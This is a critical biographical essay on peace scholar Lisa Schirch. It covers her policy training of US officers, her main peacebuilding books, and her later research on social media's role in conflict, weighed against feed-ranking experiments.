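# Lisa Schirch: from peacebuilding scholarship to technology and democratic AI

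## Training, university posts and policy work in Washington

Lisa Schirch is a peacebuilding scholar and practitioner who holds the Richard G. Starmann, Sr. professorship of the practice of peace studies at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. She taught for about 25 years at Eastern Mennonite University (EMU) in Harrisonburg, Virginia. While there, she started a programme that took peacebuilding arguments to Congress, the State Department and the Pentagon. Since about 2018 she has studied how social media affects conflict, and more recently she has worked on technology that lets large groups deliberate, including about how AI systems should behave.

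Peacebuilding is work to prevent, reduce and recover from violent conflict by changing relationships and institutions, not only by negotiating a settlement. The peace studies scholar Reina Neufeldt, whom Geraldine Balzer quotes in *The Conrad Grebel Review* (2017), says it can happen before, during or after the violence. Human security means the safety and dignity of people and communities, not only the defence of the state. By that measure, an army that holds a district has not made it secure if the residents fear the army. Schirch made versions of this point in much of what she told American officers.

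### Studies and posts

Schirch grew up in a Mennonite church in Bluffton, Ohio. Mennonites descend from the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Europe and have long taught pacifism. She attended both Goshen College in Indiana and the University of Waterloo in Ontario, though some biographies mention only one. According to Conrad Grebel University College's 2014 notice *Peace Activist and Scholar Wins Alumni Award*, she spent two years at Goshen, moved to Grebel (a Mennonite college at Waterloo) in the autumn of 1988, and received her BA in 1990. During a Goshen semester abroad, she worked in the health centre of a Nicaraguan refugee camp, cleaning the wounds of Contra soldiers, some of whom had committed atrocities against civilians. She wrote in *Confessions of a modern day pacifist*, for *The Mennonite*, that good and evil had seemed to her like separate phenomena before that experience.

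Schirch's official biography, the Keough School of Global Affairs' *Lisa Schirch*, gives 1989 as the year of her PhD from George Mason University in Virginia, and a later University of Notre Dame profile repeats it. That cannot be right, since she was still an undergraduate in 1989. From 1990 to 1992, by her own account, she worked in Ontario on First Nations land claims for the Mennonite Central Committee (MCC), the church's relief and peace agency, and she began mediating for the Washington, D.C. courts in 1992. George Mason University's *About Me* page lists the doctorate, in conflict analysis and resolution, without a year.

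The error could be a one-digit slip, 1989 for 1999, but this is a guess. The later date would fit the Grebel notice's account that John Paul Lederach, a Mennonite peace scholar who was a guest speaker during her student days, remembered her ten years later and invited her to teach at EMU. But according to the same notice, she finished the doctorate before she joined EMU, and according to the Keough School, she taught at EMU from 1995. If 1999 is correct, either she started teaching before she finished the doctorate or the 1995 date is too early.

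The Keough School lists her at EMU from 1995 to 2020. She taught there at the Center for Justice and Peacebuilding, a graduate centre that draws many students from war zones, and co-founded an undergraduate major in peace and development. Around 2010 she gave up her regular faculty position and stayed on as a research professor. By January 2017 she was also North American research director of the Toda Institute, a peace research body in Tokyo, according to the introduction to her talk *A Mennonite at the Pentagon* (2017). She later became a senior research fellow there and led its programme on social media, technology and peacebuilding. The University of Notre Dame appointed her to the Starmann visiting chair for 2021–22 and to the permanent professorship from 1 July 2022.

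### From 3D Security to the Alliance for Peacebuilding

The policy programme grew out of a sabbatical in 2005, when Schirch taught a course on peacebuilding at West Point, the US Army's academy. That August she travelled to Iraq with MCC to train local peacebuilders. The Iraqis told her that community training was welcome, but that they really needed her to teach her own government and military. For years she has repeated, in slightly different forms, one of their lines, that peacebuilding, or security, does not land in a helicopter but grows from the ground up.

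She launched the 3D Security Initiative at EMU in November 2006, according to *‘3D Security’ Draws Attention* in Peacebuilder, the magazine of her EMU centre. The three Ds stood for development, diplomacy and defence, and she complained that American policy relied on defence alone. She told the magazine that she owed the effort to her students from countries at war.

The programme was still called 3D in late January 2011, when Bluffton Icon's *EMU professor tells Bluffton audience that a shift in Iraqi, Afghan strategy is necessary* (2011) covered a lecture Schirch gave in her hometown. By November it had changed its name to 3P Human Security, which appears at the head of its *Latest News* (2011). The three Ps stand for "Partners for Peacebuilding Policy".

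On 1 July 2012 the programme left EMU for the Alliance for Peacebuilding, a Washington coalition of peacebuilding practitioners and organisations. 3P Human Security's *3P Moves to the Alliance for Peacebuilding* describes the Alliance as already the programme's closest partner in reaching the US government. Grants now passed through the Alliance, but Schirch remained at EMU as a research professor and kept teaching a class each summer, according to Augusta Free Press' *Eastern Mennonite University prof pauses military dialogue for art*, a 2012 profile. She directed the Alliance's human security work until 2015 and then stayed on as an adviser.

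Several biographies don't distinguish the policy programme's time at EMU from its time at the Alliance for Peacebuilding. The Keough School's, for example, calls Schirch founding director of the Alliance's policy programme from 2006 to 2015. Those years are right for the programme as a whole, but it belonged to EMU from November 2006 to June 2012. The Alliance's *Human Security* page gives the correct sequence.

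### Delegations, courses and a handbook

Schirch took Afghan and Iraqi students from EMU to Washington, where they told lawmakers how the United States could deal better with their countries. She also brought delegations of working peacebuilders to Congress and, from about 2007, invited officers to the EMU campus to meet the students. In the Bluffton lecture she contrasted the 60 cents of every tax dollar that went to the military with the half-cent that went to development. (The 60 cents fits the discretionary budget, the part Congress votes on each year, much better than total federal spending.) She also complained that Washington had put nearly all its effort in Iraq and Afghanistan into building up central governments that their own citizens considered corrupt, while thousands of Afghan community leaders worked for peace with hardly any American notice.

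For the other part, Schirch lectured at the Pentagon, the Marine base at Quantico, the Army War College, West Point and bases in Europe. She reduced the content to three lessons for soldiers, which 3P Human Security's *New Book and Course* summarises. The first is that every community has many kinds of civil society organisation, such as religious groups, universities, media and charities. The second is that all of them need space independent of the military to contribute to peace. The third is that soldiers may sometimes find ways to support local efforts that add to stability. She also taught how the Geneva Conventions apply to relations between soldiers and civilians.

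According to the Keough School, Schirch trained more than 1,000 foreign service and military officers. The Augusta Free Press profile reports that nearly 1,000 foreign service officers took her course on Afghan civil society in a single year, around 2011–12. If both figures are accurate and the total is not far above 1,000, most of her trainees were diplomats, although both critics and admirers describe her as the pacifist who trains soldiers.

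In May 2012 the programme co-sponsored a meeting of officials from the United Nations, the World Bank, the European Union and three US departments and agencies, along with charities and academics, and Schirch compiled a report on their terminology. The agencies did not agree on what they were being asked to protect. The World Bank spoke of "citizen security", the State Department of "civilian security", and the UN and EU of "human security". The report found that they also sometimes had conflicting expectations of one another's roles.

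The largest product came at the end, from a three-year project funded by the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. Schirch co-led the project, which was run by the Alliance, Notre Dame's Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies and the Global Partnership for the Prevention of Armed Conflict, a civil society network with its secretariat in The Hague. The partners met security forces and civil society groups in many countries and collected cases and teaching methods. The project finished in 2015 and produced two volumes dated 2016. *Handbook on Human Security: A Civil-Military-Police Curriculum*, which Schirch edited, is a course that teaches soldiers, police and civilians to work with one another. *Local Ownership in Security* is a companion set of 40 case studies of peacebuilding approaches to security. Both volumes draw on the work of a network of contributors as well as her own.

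The project responded to the usual form of "security sector reform", in which foreign advisers train and equip a country's forces. In a 2014 Eastern Mennonite University report, *CJP prof Lisa Schirch points way to better relationships, roles, for military*, Schirch objected that soldiers trained this way learn to use weapons and pick out targets but learn nothing about civil society or protecting civilians, and that the public then comes to see them as predators. Her goals for the next 50 years were armed forces that mainly do peacekeeping, disaster response and civilian protection, and courts that deal with the perpetrators of violence.

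### The pacifist objection

The first objections came from her own church. In her essay for *The Conrad Grebel Review*, Schirch recalls that some Mennonites denounced her and some wrote in church papers that she could not be a Mennonite if she engaged with the US military. Others said she should be talking to Al Qaeda or teaching the Taliban. In the blog post *Christian pacifism in the 21st century* (2011), a former student also mentions theologians who thought her work was not theological enough, and Americans outside the church who called her pacifism irresponsible because she enjoyed freedoms that soldiers had secured.

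Peacebuilders' work with the military raises two separate worries. The first is that a Mennonite's presence on a conference programme lends legitimacy to the generals involved and, by extension, to the war. The second is that the military will absorb civilian peace work. Counterinsurgency, which American forces took up in Iraq in the mid-2000s, uses schools, dialogue and village councils to win the loyalty of civilians. Insurgents then have a reason to treat the people who run these activities as part of the opposing force. Schirch's experience gives this second worry some weight. When she arrived in Afghanistan in 2010 to research the peace process, a tribal elder greeted her as one of "the tribe called Mennonite". She took this to mean that he did not count her among the soldiers, and she thought it made her safer.

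She replied in the Pentagon talk, which she gave in the EMU chapel on 20 January 2017. Eastern Mennonite University's *‘A Mennonite in the Pentagon’* reports that she began with the passage in Matthew's gospel about loving enemies, which she reads as an instruction to walk towards people one disagrees with, greet them and ask them questions. Many Mennonites, she said, habitually shun such people, as do plenty of others. She then argued that engagement works. After marching against the Gulf War in 1991, she was convinced that protest needed to come with a proposal, so she trained in conflict analysis in order to argue for peace on strategic as well as moral grounds. By her account, Iraqi development workers told her in 2005 that hunting terrorists while neglecting the safety of civilians helped insurgents to recruit, and the Pentagon had reached the same conclusion by the mid-2000s. Some military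 leaders estimated that each bomb dropped created a hundred new recruits. The courses they asked her to teach dealt with what would make local people run towards soldiers instead of away from them.

This answers the charge of keeping bad company better than it answers the other two. On legitimacy, Schirch holds that talking with people does not mean agreeing with them. In her 2007 essay *Redeeming the Power, Redeeming Ourselves*, she denied that conversation with military personnel amounts to being co-opted, and in 2012 she said that she did not support many of the policies her military contacts were pursuing. But these statements describe her own views, while her critics are concerned with how her presence looks to others. She has a stronger answer in the nonviolence writer Barbara Deming's idea of two hands, in which one hand refuses to cooperate with a wrong while the other stays outstretched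 to the person doing it. Schirch gave at least one example of such refusal at the Pentagon, where she used her lectures to challenge the military's requirement that soldiers call an adversary "the enemy".

Schirch's defence against the charge of absorption is the curriculum, which teaches that civil society needs independent space. The lesson is right, but a lecturer cannot make commanders honour it. In the chapel talk she described counterinsurgency as one of the military's "softer approaches", which is close to what the critics fear.

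In *Confessions of a modern day pacifist*, Schirch tells how her Iraqi hosts gave her an armed guard in 2005. She asked to ride in the bus with the other participants instead, but they explained that a Westerner on board would put everyone in more danger. She accepted the guard, and in the essay she asks whether that betrayed her pacifism, a question she does not claim to have settled.

### Evidence of influence

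There is good evidence that officials wanted the training. By 2012 Schirch was receiving invitations to teach almost weekly, and in 2015 the State Department made her co-chair of a working group on religion and diplomacy. The evidence that the training changed what anyone did is much weaker. The most direct testimony comes from John Agoglia, a retired US Army colonel who had directed the Army's Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute and the Counterinsurgency Training Center in Kabul. He told the Augusta Free Press that she had helped shape the thinking of many people in Afghanistan and Iraq about what local civil society could do to prevent conflict. Agoglia was well placed to know, but he had worked with Schirch for years, and he described her influence on people's thinking rather than any change to orders or budgets.

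Schirch's own examples come from the Philippines, Ghana and Kenya. In the Philippines, soldiers took classes at the Mindanao Peacebuilding Institute, which graduates of EMU's summer programme had founded, and she credits the classes with helping the army to calm tense encounters with armed groups. General Raymundo Ferrer and the peace trainer Deng Giguiento described their slow path to trust at a conference in The Hague, which Augusta Free Press covered in *EMU professor presents manual at The Hague*. In Ghana and Kenya, civil society leaders, with support from security forces, used plans made in advance to stop violence after elections. These cases make it plausible that soldiers and peacebuilders can work together effectively, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a course taught in Virginia or Washington. EMU, 3P and the Alliance report no comparison between officers who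 took her courses and officers who did not.

American policy did move towards what Schirch advocated, but the change began before she started the 3D Security Initiative. Foreign Policy In Focus describes a presidential directive that called for more civilian capacity in reconstruction and a Defense Department directive that called for stability and reconstruction capacities within the military. Both date from late 2005. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, announced a shift towards "transformational diplomacy" in January 2006, ten months before the initiative began. Schirch may well have influenced how some officers and diplomats carried out these policies, and Agoglia credits her with roughly that.

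## The main peacebuilding books and their ideas

Schirch's lectures asked soldiers to leave room for civil society. Her books are about what civil society should do with that room, and most of them share the claim that peace lasts longer when many kinds of people help to make it. (Her Keough School biography dates three of the books a year or two later than their publishers do.)

### Four kinds of peace work

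Schirch began writing *The Little Book of Strategic Peacebuilding* (2004) in Nairobi in March 2003, as the United States went to war in Iraq. She sorts peacebuilding into four kinds of action: waging conflict nonviolently, reducing direct violence, transforming relationships and building capacity. Her introduction gives examples that fit most of these. Women wage conflict nonviolently when they block the door of a negotiating room so that rebels cannot walk out. Police officers and residents reduce direct violence by patrolling the streets together at night. Mediators work to transform relationships, and a researcher helps build a society's capacity by studying how churches and women's groups influenced an election.

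Schirch argues that people working for peace in the same district often don't coordinate, partly because they have different theories of how societies change. Some think change comes through law and order, others through human rights, economic development or spiritual healing. A night patrol may prevent an attack but not address the grievance behind it, and a dialogue group may have the opposite problem. She calls peacebuilding "strategic" when people coordinate their resources and methods to pursue several goals over the long term. In *Strategic Peacebuilding* (2008), an article on the state of the field, she added that vague definitions make collaboration harder and leave funders unsure what they are paying for.

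Her own definition is very wide. The book's diagram of approaches includes both military intervention and environmental protection, which gives their practitioners a reason to meet but no way to decide whose work should come first. In his foreword to the Bosnian translation, *Priručnik za stratešku izgradnju mira* (2012), the Croatian peace trainer Goran Božičević wrote that the book's universality was both its strength and its weakness, because people in the former Yugoslavia had not yet agreed on how their wars came about or who had gained from them.

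### Ritual where negotiation fails

In *Ritual and Symbol in Peacebuilding* (2004), Schirch argues that shared meals, handshakes and photographs can achieve things that formal bargaining cannot. The idea came from the First Nations communities where she had worked before graduate school. She told the Music & Peacebuilding Podcast that meetings there began with a bowl of burning cedar and sage. People drew the smoke over their eyes and ears to see and hear good intentions, and over their mouths to speak with care. A printed list of rules could have given the same advice, but she thinks people usually change their behaviour before their minds.

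In Schirch's account, a ritual begins by using the senses to set a space apart from ordinary life. Inside that space the usual rules loosen, and people can speak from an identity that the conflict has pushed aside. Two women who arrived as a Muslim and a Jew may start talking as mothers. What they do together then changes how they see the dispute. Janine Minkler (2007) explains in her review of the book that a negotiating table tends to do the opposite, because it seats the parties as adversaries.

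One of Schirch's cases is the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, had asked President Carter to sign photographs for his eight grandchildren. Carter's secretary found out the children's names, and Carter wrote a personal note to each. Begin's eyes watered when he received the pictures, and a few minutes later he said he wanted to keep working. Schirch argues that the photographs let him act as a grandfather as well as a head of government. This is plausible, but Begin was also close to a treaty with Israel's most powerful neighbour, so we can't know how much the photographs mattered.

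An early reviewer praised the book for its many examples and for avoiding simple solutions. He found its analysis of ritual hardly deeper than an anthropology textbook's, and was surprised to read so little about the world religions. He also thought Schirch's account of Camp David favoured Israel, because she wrote about Israeli needs but only about saving face for the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat.

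Schirch opens the book with the story of a dancer at a Nazi gas chamber who glides up to a guard, takes his gun and shoots him. The story is a strange choice for a pacifist, but it illustrates her point that acting powerful can make a person powerful. She accepts that ritual can also serve hatred, and her examples in the podcast include Nazi marches and the torches that white nationalists carried in Charlottesville in 2017. Ritual can strengthen an identity, but whether that helps peace depends on the identity.

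### Six questions about a conflict

*Conflict Assessment and Peacebuilding Planning* (2013) is the most practical of the books. A conflict assessment is a structured study of who is involved in a conflict, what drives them, what power they hold, and where and when violence occurs. Schirch organises hers around six questions. The answers below for Afghanistan come mainly from her own research there, published in 2011.

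| Question | What the researcher asks | Afghanistan around 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | In what social and political setting does the conflict take place? | A weak central government, strong local councils, and neighbouring states that often made matters worse |
| Who | Who drives the conflict, and who supports peace? | The Taliban, the government, warlords and foreign forces; also local peace councils and civil society groups |
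| Why | What motivates them? | Anger at corruption and at foreign troops; for some, profit from the war |
| What | Which factors fuel or calm the conflict? | Corruption, ethnic tension and night raids fuelled it; local mediation over land and water calmed it |
| How | What power do they use? | Weapons, foreign money, and the authority of elders and religious leaders |
| When | When might things get better or worse? | The 2001 Bonn talks missed a chance by leaving out the Taliban; a foreign withdrawal might create another |

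Before any of this, the group doing the assessment should ask the same questions about itself: what it knows about the place, whom it knows there, and how local people see its motives. It may decide to stay away. If it goes ahead, it turns each finding into a "theory of change", an if-then statement that later research can check. For instance, if night raids are driving men to join the insurgency, then ending the raids should reduce recruitment.

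Schirch wants local people to lead the assessment because outsiders tend to find the problem they already know how to fix. In Afghanistan, the US aid agency USAID concluded that unemployment was driving the conflict and spent heavily on creating jobs. Local think tanks asked similar questions but blamed government corruption and the foreign troops' raids and house searches. In several east African countries, donors pushed for dialogue between tribes, while local organisations saw corruption and the need for land reform as major causes. She also argues that foreigners who promote democracy undercut their own message when they plan a country's peace without its people.

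The Afghan example shows that the choice of researcher can change the diagnosis and therefore where money is spent, but it does not prove that the local diagnosis was right. Schirch warns that insiders can be biased, that some act as gatekeepers for foreigners, and that every insider is an outsider to another group in the same region. So she recommends partnerships in which insiders contribute languages and trust, and outsiders contribute experience from other conflicts and access to governments.

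Schirch herself reports research that poses a harder problem for the method. It found no link between conflict assessment and better peacebuilding. Schirch thinks this is because organisations did assessments but then failed to use them in planning, a gap her book tries to close. But the result could also mean that assessments don't help much, and she cites no trial of her improved version.

Practitioners took up the method. GPPAC's *Conflict Analysis Field Guide* (2017), from the civil society network that helped run her human security project, lists Schirch among the people whose work it drew on. The project's lesson *Coordination on Conflict Assessment*, adapted from her book, explains to soldiers that intelligence officers look for enemy targets and keep the results secret, while conflict assessors look for causes and share what they find. She later used the same approach on technology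 products.

### A peace process for Afghanistan

Between 2009 and 2011, Schirch made five research trips to Kabul and one to Pakistan. These trips led to *Designing a Comprehensive Peace Process for Afghanistan* (2011), with contributions from three of her Afghan partners, Aziz Rafiee, Nilofar Sakhi and Mirwais Wardak. Her Keough School biography says it describes eight mechanisms for civil society participation, but the published study describes five.

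In the first, communities negotiate their own local agreements, as they did in Mali, where local ceasefires restarted stalled national talks. Schirch thought that Afghan village and district councils could do the same. The second is consultation, as in Guatemala, where the work of an assembly of civil society groups led to nearly two hundred commitments in the final peace agreement. Schirch compares this kind of process to an accordion because it alternates between small private negotiations and large public meetings. In the third, groups such as women's organisations and unions choose representatives to sit at the main table. The fourth is a referendum on the finished agreement, and the fifth uses the media, for example through opinion polls and radio phone-ins.

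Schirch reserved a confidential track for ceasefires and security arrangements, which often need secret talks. She also wanted the Taliban included, although she recognized that armed groups that oppose a settlement may wreck the talks if they attend. Shutting them out gives them more reason to wreck the agreement later.

Caroline Hartzell, writing for Chatham House in 2014, knew of only three works that examined an Afghan peace process by comparison with other countries, and Schirch's study was one of them. But nobody put its design into practice. In 2019, according to the Middle East Institute's *Afghanistan's Unending Wars*, the Taliban were talking to the United States but still refusing to negotiate with the Afghan government. The United States and the Taliban signed a deal in February 2020, and the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. A narrow process had failed, as Schirch had predicted,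 but the Taliban were also winning the war, and a broader process might have failed too.

### Extremism, protest and negotiation

*The Ecology of Violent Extremism* (2018), a collection Schirch edited, applies an idea from her conflict assessment book to terrorism. It treats an extremist group as one part of a system that also includes repressive governments, easy access to weapons, inequality and the foreign forces sent to fight the group. Each part affects the others, so killing a leader changes little if the conditions that produced his followers remain. This view fits the military leaders' estimate that bombing created recruits, but it does less to explain why most people who live under the same conditions never join an extremist group.

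In the same year, Schirch and the activist trainer Nadine Bloch published *SNAP: Synergizing Nonviolent Action and Peacebuilding*, a training guide. Protesters and mediators often distrust each other's methods, but Bloch and Schirch argue that each group needs the other. Mediators struggle when one side is much stronger, since that side has little reason to concede anything. Activists can pressure the stronger side but may have less experience turning that pressure into an agreement.

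The order matters, and the guide explains it with a model that the peace scholar Adam Curle devised in 1971. In an unequal relationship, people first have to become aware of the injustice. Nonviolent action then brings the two sides closer to equal power, so that negotiation has a chance of producing a fair result. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Powering to Peace* (2017) adapts the same model. In practice the stages overlap, and a movement may need to resume protests when talks stall. The women who block the door in the *Little Book*, for example, use protest to keep a negotiation going.

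The United States Institute of Peace, which published the guide, credits Curle, Schirch and several others with decades of earlier work on the idea, and presents the guide as one of the first to turn it into exercises for grassroots groups. The Commons Library's table of contents shows that most units open with a story from a real campaign, such as Liberia's women's peace movement, the American civil rights movement or the 2006 democracy movement in Nepal. Most of these campaigns succeeded, so they show that protest followed by negotiation can work, but not how often it fails.

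### Does participation make peace last?

Schirch expects that it does, for several reasons. People who helped to shape an agreement are more likely to support it. Talks that include only armed groups reward them for taking up arms, a point she also made in *Afghan Civil Society and a Comprehensive Peace Process* (2011). Unarmed groups raise grievances that commanders would rather ignore, such as corruption. People who take part also get practice in settling disputes, which they will need if the country is to govern itself democratically.

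Her evidence comes mainly from case comparisons. She notes that about half of all peace agreements fail and cites a 2008 article by Anthony Wanis-St. John and Darren Kew as evidence that civil society's involvement is often the critical factor in those that succeed. She also draws on Catherine Barnes's studies of public participation in South Africa, Guatemala and Mali.

Comparisons like these can't easily show whether inclusion caused agreements to last longer. Governments and rebels who let churches, unions and women's groups into the talks may already have been more willing to compromise. Their countries may also have had stronger civil societies or more foreign help, as Guatemala did. Either difference would make inclusive agreements last longer even if inclusion did nothing. The comparisons could also understate the effect of inclusion if mediators turn to the public only after talks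 between leaders have broken down.

Schirch's definition makes this worse, because the "comprehensive" peace processes she credits with a better record also had international security guarantees, economic investment and demilitarised zones. Any of these could have kept the peace. She says nobody could prove that the publicity campaigns before referendums on peace agreements produced the results, but she does not apply the same caution to her main claim.

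Researchers can learn more by tracing a demand from a public meeting into an agreement and then into law. Guatemala's assembly clearly changed the contents of its peace agreement. But in 1999 Guatemalan voters rejected constitutional amendments meant to carry out parts of the accords, so broad participation in the talks had not secured broad support for the results. Tunisia is another discouraging case from *SNAP*. Civil society groups brokered a political settlement there in 2013, but the president suspended parliament in 2021. There is good evidence that participation can change the terms of a peace, and it is plausible that participation also makes peace last, though Schirch has not shown this.

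### Criticism of her own field

In *Decolonising Peacebuilding* (2022), written for the Berghof Foundation in Berlin and the Toda Institute, Schirch asks whose participation peacebuilders have been organising. She describes a range of approaches between two extremes. At one end, local people set the goals and pursue social justice, often against their own governments. At the other, foreign governments plan for stability, work alongside security forces and hire local groups as "implementing partners". These groups answer to their donors, while residents can do little to hold the donors to account when a plan goes wrong.

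Some of this was in her earlier books. In 2011 she worried that westernised elites would take the seats reserved for Afghan civil society, and in 2013 she reported that local people found some donor programmes neocolonial. In the new essay she goes further and says that foreign agencies too often choose elite urban organisations as their "local" partners, and that these organisations may replace real grassroots organising. Her ten-point agenda includes more support for protest movements, reparations or fairer trade for countries that colonial powers exploited, and local funding for peace work so that it does not depend on foreign donors.

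The criticism also applies to her own work, although she does not say so. Her Afghan study had North American funding, the US Congress finances its publisher, and her main partners were established organisations, several of them in Kabul. Her courses for American officers were part of the military side of the field, which she now criticised. Her comparison is also uneven, because she describes social justice peacebuilding mostly by its ideals and stability peacebuilding mostly by its record.

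The agenda's goals of local control and broad participation can conflict. Her Afghan research had already shown this, since the traditional councils she wanted to build on were made up of male elders. In 2022 she proposed that women, young people and minorities should lead, and that diverse local people should decide how outsiders support them. She does not explain who should decide when local leaders refuse to accept this.

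Other peacebuilders were reaching similar conclusions. Peace Direct, a British charity that supports local peace groups, ran a global consultation. Its report, *Race, Power, and Peacebuilding*, found that organisations in richer countries controlled the field's research and set its priorities. Schirch had warned that people who benefit from the present system might settle for symbolic gestures. In January 2026, after five years of trying to change its own practices, Peace Direct warned that "decolonise" risked becoming a buzzword.

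## How she turned to social media and platform design

In 2018 the Toda Peace Institute began a programme on technology and peacebuilding, which Schirch led. She came to the subject fairly late. Groups such as Build Up and the PeaceTech Lab had worked on it since the early 2010s, when many people still expected Facebook and Twitter to spread democracy. According to the University of Notre Dame, she became interested when she realised that social media was changing politics and democratic institutions. She gave a more practical reason in *Tech Ethics* (2021), an essay for The Conrad Grebel Review, writing that if a platform's design can raise or lower violence, "peacebuilders need to be talking with tech engineers".

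Her first brief for the programme, *Social Media Impacts on Social & Political Goods* (2018), is mostly a survey of other people's research. She credits social media with helping protesters to organise, relief agencies to respond to disasters and small charities to reach the public. Her list of harms is nearly twice as long as her list of benefits and ranges from distraction to genocide. Some of her remedies already concerned design. She wanted platforms to create chance encounters with unfamiliar opinions, an idea she took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and to consult professional dialogue facilitators.

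### Ten cases, then thirteen

Most research on social media and conflict came from the United States, Britain, Germany and Myanmar, so in 2019 the programme published studies of ten other places, from Venezuela to Northern Ireland. In her synthesis, *Social Media Impacts on Conflict Dynamics* (2020), Schirch linked social media to growing polarisation in eight of them, government repression in seven and larger-scale violence in five. Her 2021 book, *Social Media Impacts on Conflict and Democracy*, added chapters on Myanmar, Sri Lanka and activists who campaigned online for peace between India and Pakistan. She edited the book and wrote its first two chapters and its last, while other researchers wrote the thirteen case studies.

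These counts can't show how often social media leads to violence. The programme had asked its authors for examples of disinformation and hate speech, and unsurprisingly they found some. It also had no comparison group of similar countries where people used social media less. Schirch acknowledged the problem in the synthesis, writing that there is "no direct causal link between social media and violent conflict or polarisation". Her research supports that cautious statement better than it supports her description of Facebook in *Tech Ethics* as "a weapon of mass destruction".

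### From advertising to violence

Schirch's causal argument starts with how Facebook and YouTube make money. They are free for most users and earn their income from advertisers. (The 2018 brief reports that Facebook's profits rose from $26 billion in 2016 to $40 billion in 2017, but those figures are close to its advertising revenue, not its profits.) Advertisers want to reach specific groups, so the companies collect data on what users post, where they are and whom they know. The longer people stay, the more advertisements they see and the more data the companies can collect.

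The companies therefore design their platforms to keep people on them longer. They add Like buttons and endless scrolling, and they use ranking algorithms to predict which posts will keep each person looking. Fear and anger hold attention well, so hateful and false posts tend to rank higher. In a talk summarised in *Social Cohesion and Conflict Dynamics on Social Media* (2021), Schirch added that people see more of what they already believe, which makes their views more extreme. Where a society already has deep divisions, some people then turn to violence. She thinks platforms worsen existing weaknesses, such as distrust of newspapers or old ethnic grievances, rather than create the hatred from nothing.

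The first steps of the argument are well supported, since the companies' own accounts show where their money comes from. The evidence on whether platforms amplify outrage is harder to interpret. Schirch relies on an MIT study of Twitter from 2006 to 2017, which found that false news spread faster than true news and reached more people. In the 2021 talk she used it to argue that disinformation and hate speech travel six times faster than the truth. But the study compared true and false stories and did not measure hate speech. Twitter also showed posts mostly chronologically until 2016, so the result probably reflects what people chose to share more than what an algorithm showed them.

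Spandana Singh's case study of India is the most detailed on violence. Between July 2017 and July 2018, mobs killed 33 people and injured at least 99 in 69 reported attacks on suspected child abductors. Messages on WhatsApp had fuelled the attacks, including a video of two men in helmets snatching a child from a motorcycle, edited from a Pakistani public service advertisement against kidnapping. Singh thinks people believed such rumours because trust in the news media had fallen and many new internet users had little practice in judging what they saw. WhatsApp and similar services made sharing very fast, and India already had a history of caste and communal violence.

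This is strong evidence that a messaging service can help spread a rumour that leads to killings, but poor evidence for a chain that begins with advertising. WhatsApp carried no advertisements at the time and had no ranked feed, and people forwarded the video to one another. Speed, reach and privacy mattered instead, and Schirch lists these separately as features of digital communication in general. The remedy was also different, since WhatsApp limited the forwarding of messages. A study that Schirch cites in her *Blueprint on Prosocial Tech Design Governance* (2025) found that this slowed false news without infringing anyone's right to speak.

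### What happens when researchers change the feed

*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* cites reviews which found that people who use social media more tend to be more polarised, but also tend to know more about politics and take part in it more. These correlations don't show which came first, so experiments that change people's feeds at random are a better test.

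Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run several experiments during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranked feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as Schirch's account of ranking predicts, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But they did not become detectably less polarised. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. That made no measurable difference to their political attitudes either. This counts against the idea that echo chambers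 drive polarisation and that chance encounters would cure it.

These null results have limits. Three months is short for people who had used Facebook for years. Meta also had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of the study, so the ranked feed may have been milder than usual. And each experiment changed individuals' feeds but not the society around them. If ranking has led politicians and newspapers to write angrier posts, a user who switches to a chronological feed is still exposed to them.

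A later experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did find an effect. During the 2024 US campaign, they used a language model to find posts in the feeds of 1,256 X users that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down for ten days. People who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt cooler by a similar amount. The effect was small but quick. The experiment shows that hostile posts can make people more hostile, but not that X's normal ranking makes them more hostile than a chronological feed would.

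In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions to the right on several issues but had no significant effect on hostility between the parties. Switching it off did not reverse the change in opinions, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed.

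In *Social Media Can Support or Undermine Democracy* (2025), an essay for The Conversation, Schirch wrote that some technology executives now want political power as well as profit, and that Elon Musk had changed X's algorithm to highlight right-wing content. The experiment supports her claim that ranking can steer political views, but it doesn't show who decided that X's ranking should do so.

The evidence supports parts of Schirch's causal chain. Ranking keeps people on a platform longer, and what they see there can change how they feel about opponents. The claim that ranking for attention has made whole societies more polarised remains unproven. None of these experiments measured violence, so her cases are still her only evidence for that last link. The experiments also all took place in the United States, whose institutions are much stronger than those in most of her cases.

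### Lessons from the Amish

In *Tech Ethics*, Schirch draws three principles for technology from Anabaptism, the tradition that Mennonites share with the Amish. Early Anabaptists insisted that adults decide for themselves what to believe. From this she takes a principle of agency, that technology should not manipulate people or spy on them. Early Anabaptists also distrusted outside authorities but trusted what their own community decided after discussion. She calls this nonconformity, and concludes that a community should judge a technology before adopting it. Finally, they took Jesus's teaching on loving enemies as a guide to conduct, from which she concludes that technology should help build peace between divided groups.

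The Amish practise nonconformity most literally. Before members adopt a device, the community considers how it would affect their relationships. It may allow washing machines but forbid television. Members cannot own cars, but they can hire someone to drive them to hospital. Schirch describes the approach as "Go slow, be careful, and check with the community".

She recommends that companies use the conflict assessment she had developed for peacebuilders. Before launching a product, designers would ask who has a stake in it, what divisions already exist among the people it will affect, and what it might do to the most marginalised. They would also consult people outside the company. In India, such a review might have connected easy message forwarding with the history of mob violence, though that connection is much easier to see in hindsight.

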